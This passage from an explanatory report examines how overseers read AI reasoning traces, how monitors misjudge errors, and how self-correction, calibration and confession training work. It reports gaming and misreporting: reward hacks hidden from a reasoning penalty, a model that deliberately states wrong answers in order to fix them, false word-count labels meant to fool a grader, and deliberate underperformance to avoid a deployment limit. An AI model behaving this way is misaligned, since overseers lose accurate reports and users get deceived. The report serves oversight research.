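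Jia and Mu sorted 21,238 continuations by how the model handled an error. In 45%, the model ignored the error and reached the right answer without comment (silent bypass). In 27%, it pointed out the error and recovered (self-correction). In 28%, it followed the error to a wrong answer (error propagation). These shares depended heavily on how hard the problems were for the model.

| Problems | Accuracy without inserted errors | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
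|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The inserted errors were numerical in GSM8K and verbal in the other two sets, which could have explained part of the difference. So Jia and Mu also inserted verbal errors into GSM8K, and only 6.5% led to a wrong answer. Numerical errors led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in a hard arithmetic task, compared with 3.9% in GSM8K. Difficulty mattered much more than the type of error. Errors early in a solution were also more likely to spread than late ones (33.5% against 22.5%).

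Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend and followed the errors more often. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed them much less often, in 17% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard and at most about 5% on the other two sets.

The figure for self-correction is probably too high. Another language model assigned the labels, and when two people checked 500 of them, they judged many of the labeled self-corrections to be silent bypasses. In a random sample, the checkers also found less error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard (24% instead of 44%), but still more than on the easier sets. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers supplied the errors, so larger models making their own mistakes may behave differently.

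Jia and Mu's experiment shows that an overseer can't infer from a written error alone that the answer is wrong. It doesn't establish their claim that a trace carries no useful signal on easy tasks because the model ignores its own reasoning. A model can ignore one altered step because the question and the earlier correct steps are still in its context, and it may depend on those steps.

Models' own errors can be harmless too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics problems from three leading models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a genuine error. In eight of these, the error was in a line of thought that the model dropped or repaired. In another 14, it was in a side remark or a calculation whose exact result didn't affect the answer. The other two lacked a valid argument for their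 answer. But overseers shouldn't dismiss errors, because the remaining 83 solutions with an error ended in a wrong answer.

### What a tidy answer leaves out

In the same physics solutions, about one correct final answer in six came with an error, so a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A final answer can also omit influences that the model mentioned in its trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a reasoning model. When the trace acknowledged the hint, an overseer who read only the answer would have missed this 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint, so even an overseer who reads the whole trace may miss an influence.

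The paper suggests flagging any difference between the reasoning trace and the answer as possible omitted reasoning. This would catch many hidden influences, but it would also flag an assistant that first suspected the database, then found lost packets and reported only the network problem. An overseer needs to ask whether the omitted part still matters. An abandoned diagnosis usually doesn't, unless the assistant has already acted on it or told someone about it.

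Overseers may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues asked language models to find errors in physics solutions and varied what they told the models about the correct answer. When they told the models that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer. When they gave the models a wrong answer that conflicted with a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of these new flags, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the reference labels showed no error.

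An overseer who is already convinced that the database is at fault could make the same mistake with the outage assistant. The overseer might accept a poor argument for blaming the database and find imaginary flaws in a good argument for blaming the network. Overseers can reduce this risk by judging the reasoning before they learn what others think the answer is.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

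These misreadings would matter less if overseers had a better source of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that traces offer an unusual opportunity that developers should try to preserve.

Part of their argument is that language models must use the text they write as working memory for any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps. While a model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. People can usually read this text because models learn from human language.

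Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which is less dependable but can still expose misconduct. Standard training rewards only the final result, so it puts less pressure on models to produce traces that look good. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose these advantages by rewarding traces for their style or content, by using architectures that reason without text, or simply by scaling up training that doesn't reward legibility.

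A trace is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, and a harmless-looking one is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing anything out. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and future models may hide their reasoning. A strict commitment not to shape traces could also rule out training that makes models reason more safely.

The argument has already weakened for some models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without a reasoning trace. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remained legible and informative.

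If a model uses its reasoning trace as working memory, the trace will contain guesses, false starts and options the model rejects. A trace without these wouldn't be useful to overseers, and a developer who tries to remove them may also lose the rest of the evidence.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google saw this happen in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to earn reward, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

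Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during the run. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though hacks had become more common.

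In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, because models can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring when nobody penalises their reasoning.

Overseers risk losing useful evidence when they punish provisional thoughts. A penalty on suspicious words would apply to both "I'll hard-code the expected output" and "I could hard-code the expected output, but that would be cheating". The model can avoid the penalty in either case by not writing the sentence. The overseer then loses a warning of misconduct in the first case and evidence of a good decision in the second.

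Penalising mistaken interim answers might have a similar effect. If training punished the outage assistant whenever it named the wrong cause in its trace, it might learn to write down fewer of its guesses without guessing any better. This is an extrapolation, since Google's run penalised shortcuts, not honest mistakes.

Some supervision of reasoning may still be worthwhile. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning trace to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimization pressure was low. But a developer who does this needs to check the model's behaviour independently, as Google did by looking for signs of hacking in the solutions. Overseers can also respond to a worrying thought without training against it, for example by investigating it or requiring approval for the next action.

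### The missing evidence on false alarms

None of these studies measured how often overseers mistake a rejected option for the model's intention, or an interim answer for its final one. Jia and Mu expect errors that the model ignores to cause false alarms, but they didn't ask any overseer to read the altered traces. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people could identify which earlier step had caused a later one, which is a different skill from recognising that the model has dropped an idea.

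The closest evidence comes from the physics solutions. Without a reference answer, the eight monitors wrongly flagged about 35% of the sound solutions on average, ranging from 4% for Claude Fable 5 to 92% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a pilot study, exploratory reasoning was also the main source of disagreement among the human annotators. The researchers settled on a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

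These figures don't apply directly to oversight of misconduct. The monitors were looking for physics mistakes, and the solutions were numbered explanations that the models wrote on request, which are probably tidier than ordinary traces.

How often an overseer mistakes rejected options for intentions matters because rejected options may be far more common than bad intentions. Suppose that in 1,000 traces, the assistant intends something forbidden in 10 and considers but rejects something forbidden in 200. If the overseer catches 9 of the 10 and mistakes 10% of the 200 for bad intentions, 20 of its 29 alarms are false. If it mistakes only 1% of them, 2 of its 11 alarms are false.

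Korbak and colleagues note that a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable when the model can easily try again. It is less acceptable when each alarm interrupts repairs to a shop that is already offline. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose five indicators, but none is a false-alarm rate. Their indicator for detection is the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, which a monitor could reduce to zero by flagging everything.

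Researchers could measure how often overseers misread provisional reasoning by using matched pairs of traces. In both traces, the assistant considers restarting the database without approval, but in one it then asks the engineer and in the other it goes ahead. Overseers would read some traces of each kind in full and others only up to just before the assistant decides, and the researchers would count the alarms in each case.

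## Measuring and training well-judged retraction

A developer who wants the outage assistant to retract its errors, and only its errors, needs a score that rises as the assistant gets better at this. Training usually raises whatever score it rewards, so the choice of score also affects what the assistant learns.

### A scorecard for retractions

Suppose the assistant gives 200 diagnoses, 60 of them wrong, and later retracts 20, including 15 wrong ones.

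| Diagnoses | Retracted | Left standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Right | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Retraction recall is 15/60, or 25%, and retraction precision is 15/20, or 75%. An assistant that retracted at random would have a precision of about 30%, the share of its diagnoses that are wrong, so this one has some ability to pick out its errors. But the precision estimate is based on only 20 retractions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 51% to 91%.

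Precision also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a new version gets only 20 of 200 diagnoses wrong, but retracts the same proportions of wrong and right diagnoses as before. It would retract five wrong ones and about six right ones, so its precision would drop to 44%, although it is no worse at recognising its own errors. A developer comparing two versions should therefore also look at the share of right diagnoses retracted, which is 3.6% for both versions (5 of 140 for the old one).

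These counts leave out when the assistant retracts, how confident it was, and what the engineer did in the meantime. Two assistants could both match the table exactly, with 15 retracted errors each, but assistant A might retract 14 of them before the engineer acts on them and assistant B only three. In this example, the engineer acts on every wrong diagnosis that hasn't yet been retracted and loses ten minutes each time. She loses four minutes whenever the assistant retracts a right diagnosis.

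Assistant A also states 95% confidence in 100 of its diagnoses and gets 95 of them right. It states 45% confidence in the other 100 and gets 45 right. Assistant B states 90% confidence every time.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction recall | 25% | 25% |
| Retraction precision | 75% | 75% |
| Errors withdrawn before the engineer acts | 14 | 3 |
| Minutes lost | 480 | 590 |
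| Brier score of the first diagnosis | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The gap is probably larger than 110 minutes, because Assistant A gives 55 of its 60 wrong diagnoses with 45% confidence. An engineer who checks those diagnoses before acting on them would avoid most of the useless restarts without any retraction.

### Baselines from a self-correction benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) compared 11 methods for making a model revise its answers to questions on common sense, mathematics and programming. Some methods only prompt the model to re-examine its answer, others give it tools such as web search, and a few fine-tune it.

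For two of the methods, the paper reports how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced a wrong answer with a right one (the correction rate) and a right answer with a wrong one (the misjudgment rate). The correction rate is stricter than retraction recall because it also requires a correct replacement. With CoVe, in which the model checks its own answer, the correction rate was 40.8% and the misjudgment rate was 7.5%. With RARR, which looks for outside evidence, they were 47.1% and 4.5%.

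Whether such a method helps depends on how accurate the model already is. If 60 of 200 answers are wrong, CoVe's rates imply that it would correct about 24 answers and make 10 correct ones wrong. If only 10 are wrong, the same rates imply four corrections and 14 new errors. The break-even accuracy is the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction and new-error rates, which is 84% for CoVe and 91% for RARR. A better model would probably have different rates, but the calculation shows why routine rechecking can harm a model that is nearly always right.

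The average results fit this pattern. The correction methods raised the models' average accuracy on GPQA by 12.7 percentage points, from 18.6% without correction, but lowered it on GSM8K by 1.4 points, from 86.5%. DeepSeek-V3, which started near the top on most benchmarks, gained little and took notably longer.

Outside feedback made a large difference to one method, Reflexion, which lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions by 16 points without tools and raised it by two points with them. Tie and colleagues used about 100 questions per set and models that are now old, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little.

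### The Martingale Score

The scores so far all require the right answers, which a developer often doesn't have. The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues proposed, needs only the assistant's confidence before and after it reasons. If *b* is the initial confidence and Δ*b* is the change, the method fits the line

Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + ε

to many questions, where ε is the part that the line doesn't explain. The score is the slope β₁. Under the martingale property, the slope should be zero, because initial confidence shouldn't predict the change. With a score of 0.1, claims that start at 80% confidence rise by six points more, on average, than claims that start at 20%. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, because the reasoning tends to strengthen whatever the model already leaned towards.

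The models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. GPT-4o also rated the confidence expressed in each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score when the models reasoned step by step.

| Domain | What the model had to judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Future events, from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Opinions that Reddit users post to invite counterarguments | 0.103 |
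| OpenReview | Whether a conference would accept a paper, given its reviews | 0.086 |

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions. The scores are per reasoning step, so the bias can build up over a long trace. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average (0.072, against 0.075 with no instruction). Having two copies of a model debate forecasting questions looked more promising, since none of the 18 debate scores in that domain differed significantly from zero.

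In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would earn, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score worse than 0.25. He et al. describe the link as causal, but it is a correlation across setups, and they could not show it for OpenReview. They left external evidence, such as search results, for future work.

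A positive score can also be harmless, because the model may only be correcting underconfident first estimates. Suppose a model starts at 60% on claims that are true 80% of the time and at 40% on claims that are true 20% of the time, and then reasons its way to 80% and 20%. Its confidence moves predictably in the direction it already leaned, but its Brier score improves. Developers should therefore check the Brier score wherever the answers are available.

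A score of zero can be just as misleading. An assistant that never changes its confidence scores zero, however much evidence it ignores. So does one that becomes ten points more confident about everything, because the intercept β₀ absorbs a uniform shift. Entrenchment on some questions can also cancel out overreaction on others. Errors in measuring the initial confidence lower the slope and can hide entrenchment, because a rating that is too high by chance makes the next change look like a fall.

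### Movement compared with uncertainty removed

Large swings in confidence are reasonable if the assistant learns a lot in the process. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test that compares movement in confidence with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in confidence, and uncertainty at confidence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. For a rational reasoner, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so the test also works on investigations that haven't yet reached an answer.

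In the earlier network test, the assistant began 100 investigations at 90% confidence, fell to 40% in 15 of them and rose to almost 99% in the other 85. Average movement is 0.044, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.090 to 0.046. If the assistant instead overreacted to lost packets and fell to 10% in those 15 cases, movement would rise to 0.103, but measured uncertainty would fall by only 0.067. Movement would then be 54% larger than the fall in uncertainty, which it should match.

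The algebra shows what the test detects. If confidence goes from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

The right-hand side is positive when confidence moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Excess movement therefore means the assistant's confidence moves back towards 50% more often than the evidence justifies. Augenblick and Rabin explain that overreaction and neglect of earlier evidence typically produce too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias produce too little.

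At *p* = 50%, the expression is zero whatever happens next, so an assistant that always moves from 50% to 75% passes even though its updates are entirely predictable. A single investigation with very small changes can't show that an assistant is irrational either. Augenblick and Rabin recommend applying the usual statistical test only to data with a total movement of at least 3, or about 68 investigations like those in the network example. Large random errors in the stated confidence also add movement, so extracting it carelessly could make a steady assistant look erratic.

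An assistant that never changes its confidence also passes this test, because both quantities are zero. Neither test can replace checking whether an assistant's answers are right.

### What different rewards encourage

Rewarding only the final diagnosis gives the assistant no reason to be careful with interim claims. An assistant that blames the database for nine minutes and the network in the tenth gets the same reward as one that blamed the network throughout.

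This reward doesn't reliably teach correction either. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a Gemini model answer each problem twice and rewarded only the second answer. Both answers improved, but the second answer's advantage over the first did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. On the training problems, answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer earned as much reward as learning to correct errors.

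The obvious remedy is to reward improvement. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues' final method adds a bonus α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), which makes the total

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (1 − α)*r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂.

They recommend an α above 1, which gives the first answer a negative weight in the total reward. A model would then get a higher reward for answering wrongly and correcting itself (1 + α) than for being right twice (2). In their experiments, first answers nevertheless became more accurate, perhaps because other parts of the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

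Rewarding a model for correcting itself can teach it to make mistakes it can then fix. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They tested a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for giving a right answer twice. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, state a wrong answer on purpose and then fix it. Its overall reasoning eventually got worse. Users might not realize that such errors are deliberate, since people can take self-correction as a sign of competence.

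A developer can avoid both problems by scoring the confidence of every claim the reader sees with a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score is one. Let *p* be the assistant's real confidence and *q* the confidence it states. Its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is smallest when *q* = *p*, and the assistant can't reduce the second term by changing what it states. If its real confidence is 65%, its expected penalty is 0.23 if it states 65% and 0.29 if it states 90%.

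If the penalty applies every minute to whatever claim is on the screen, the expected total is the sum of the expected penalties for each minute. Each is smallest when the stated confidence matches the assistant's actual confidence at that moment, so slow retraction increases the expected total. If new logs lower the assistant's confidence in the database diagnosis from 90% to 20%, leaving "90%" on the screen adds an expected 0.65 per minute, compared with 0.16 if the assistant changes it to "20%".

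Silence needs a penalty too. An uncertain claim always has some expected penalty, so if silence had none, the assistant would do best to say nothing until it was certain. The developer can treat silence as a stated confidence of 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. The expected penalty for an honestly stated confidence, *p*(1 − *p*), is never more than 0.25, so the assistant never does worse on average by stating its confidence than by staying silent. The developer also has to set the question in advance. Otherwise the assistant could earn a good score from trivial claims, such as that the next log file will contain timestamps.

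The Brier penalty doesn't include the disruption of a change. The developer could add a fixed penalty for each revision, but the assistant would then leave small inaccuracies uncorrected. With a revision penalty of 0.04 and one minute left, it would update only if its confidence had moved by more than 20 percentage points. This is sensible if small changes distract the engineer, but the screen won't always show the assistant's current confidence.

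The derivation also assumes that the assistant can't influence which claims are scored. If the developer scores only the diagnoses that the engineer acts on, the assistant can avoid penalties by sounding too doubtful for her to act.

### Training models to correct themselves

The reward with the improvement bonus is part of SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. SCoRe has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were before training. In the second, which uses the bonus, it learns to improve both answers. The model is told only that there might be an error, so it has to work out whether there is one. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, as percentages of all problems.

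| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In mathematics, asking the model to look for errors lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Here, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. In programming, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, more of the benefit came from corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

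Later researchers tried to give models more examples of successful correction. Ding and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to a model's answer led to a correction in at most 0.3% of cases, too few for reinforcement learning to teach much. Their method, Octopus, creates more examples by recombining attempts. The model makes eight attempts at a question, each with a first answer, a marker and a second answer. Pairing every first answer with every second answer gives 64 combinations. Octopus selects 16 of these, balancing good and bad outcomes and favouring pairs that go from wrong to right.

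The model then trains on these pairs without learning to write the bad first answers. Early in training, only the second answer counts. Later, the first answer counts only if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the model gets no credit for an error it goes on to correct.

Ding and colleagues first taught Qwen3-VL-8B the format with 10,000 examples, then trained it on about 39,000 questions. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 71.7%. A standard method that generated 16 fresh attempts per question reached 70.7%, but each training step took almost 40% longer. Accuracy reached only 68.6% when answers were paired at random, so the choice of pairs mattered. But ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced most of the 9.5-point gain, and the benchmark scores don't separate better corrections from better first answers.

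*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The first stage, called Step-DPO, teaches the model to prefer right steps to wrong ones. A later stage uses 8,416 partial solutions that end in a wrong step, and teaches the model to prefer a continuation that flags the error and fixes the step over one that builds on it.

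Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the two stages together raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. Step-DPO alone accounts for 0.9 and 0.3 points, so explicit training in correction added only 0.2 and 0.4. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error raised the combined gains to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

The paper also compares its method with two other ways of training self-correction in Llama 3.1 8B. The model flagged fewer of its wrong steps after the new training (33% to 36%) than after the rival methods (50% to 55%), but its final answers were more accurate. Flagging more wrong steps is therefore a poor target by itself. The paper concludes that its models correct themselves more selectively, but the evidence is unclear because the paper defines its "self-correction rate" as a success rate and then discusses it as a frequency.

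### Training against disagreement

Improving a model's answers doesn't necessarily make it better at handling objections. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) retested SCoRe on Qwen3-8B in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. Across nine benchmarks, SCoRe raised the model's accuracy after a challenge from 50.0% to 53.2%, but in a separate test the model abandoned right answers about as often as before.

Their own method, Self-Disagreement, trains one model to answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether the opposing answer is right, and then give a final answer. The reward covers the first answer, the judgement and the final answer, with equal penalties for giving up a right answer and for rejecting a valid objection. The model gets no reward for arguing well against itself, so it has no incentive to write weak objections. Average accuracy after a challenge rose to 55.9%.

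They then tested the model with 327 questions and 17 sources of opposing arguments, most of them other models.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Reached the right answer after a right challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

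The models also became much more reluctant to accept valid objections, even though the training penalised rejecting a valid objection as heavily as accepting an invalid one. They distinguished right from wrong challenges better than before, so they hadn't just become more stubborn. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on who objects. Among cases where exactly one side is right, the untrained Qwen model does better if the challenger is right more than about 54% of the time. An engineer who has just replaced a network switch may well be right that often.

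Training worked better when the objections were relevant to the answer. With irrelevant objections, the average gain on the nine benchmarks fell from 5.9 points to 2.7. When a larger model wrote the objections, the gain was 5.1 points, so the model's own objections were good enough.

All these methods score answers as right or wrong, so none of them rewards honest confidence directly.

### Training models to confess

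A model may avoid admitting an error if the admission lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that removes this penalty. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to report whether the answer met each instruction and to note any doubts. A separate grader rewards this confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the main answer.

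In one example, a user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model falsely wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to mislead the grader. In its confession, it admitted that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that exploits the grader of its task might still be honest with the grader of its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. If the model lies in its confession, it again has a 50% chance of success. But a truthful confession can point to the line of code that cheats, which a grader can easily verify, so honesty earns more reward there. In the word-counting experiment, the main grader became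 less accurate as the model learned to fool it, while the confessions became almost perfectly accurate under the same weak grader.

The argument depends on the violation being easy to prove. If the grader can't tell whether an answer was acceptable, the claim "I followed every instruction" may be as hard to disprove as the answer itself.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and not confessing. The share of violations it failed to confess also depends on how often it broke an instruction. That share would be about 9% if it broke one in half of the tests, and 44% if it broke one in a tenth of them.

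Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore likely to be least useful for ordinary factual errors, which models often fail to retract because they still treat the answer as true. Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more explicit about its violations, but in a test of deliberate underperformance, it tended to admit giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to avoid a deployment limit.

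A confession becomes a retraction only if the user sees it. Suppose the outage assistant tells an overseer that it never checked the network, but its answer to the engineer still blames the database. The engineer has no new reason to delay the restart. A program could check the confession before the user sees the answer, and hold back or amend the answer if the assistant has confessed to a serious omission.

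### A proposed evaluation

The following design is a proposal, not an existing benchmark. It would combine the separate measures in a setting where mistakes have visible consequences.

A developer would prepare 500 simulated outages with known causes and release the logs minute by minute. The assistant could give or change its probabilities for each cause at any time, and silence would count as equal probabilities. In some outages, someone would object to the diagnosis, with or without a good reason. Engineers would read the assistant's reports and decide when to restart a machine. They would be randomly assigned to see open retractions, silent replacements, or only the final diagnosis. A comparison group would never see the wrong diagnosis.

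| Aspect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the diagnosis is right when the engineer acts |
| Stability | Retraction recall and precision, unjustified flips, and movement compared with uncertainty removed |
| Calibration | The Brier score of the probabilities on the screen, minute by minute |
| Reader outcomes | Minutes offline, and reliance on the withdrawn cause the next day |

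The developer should judge which assistant is better by minutes offline, because this measure includes the effects of wrong diagnoses, slow answers and needless changes. The other measures help explain the result. For example, if two assistants lose the same amount of time, one may be retracting good diagnoses while the other waits too long to give a diagnosis. The developer can also compare the retraction rate with the bound for the stated confidence.

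The developer should also check whether the assistant gives deliberately poor first answers. A separate test could give the assistant the same early logs and ask for a single answer that it can't revise. If the assistant does much better there than in its first reports to the engineers, it may have learned to save its best answer for the correction.

The number of outages needed depends on the size of the improvement the developer wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retraction recall from 25% to 40%, the developer needs about 150 wrong diagnoses from each assistant. If 30% of diagnoses are wrong, that takes about 500 outages. Testing a more accurate assistant would take more outages, because it makes fewer errors to retract.
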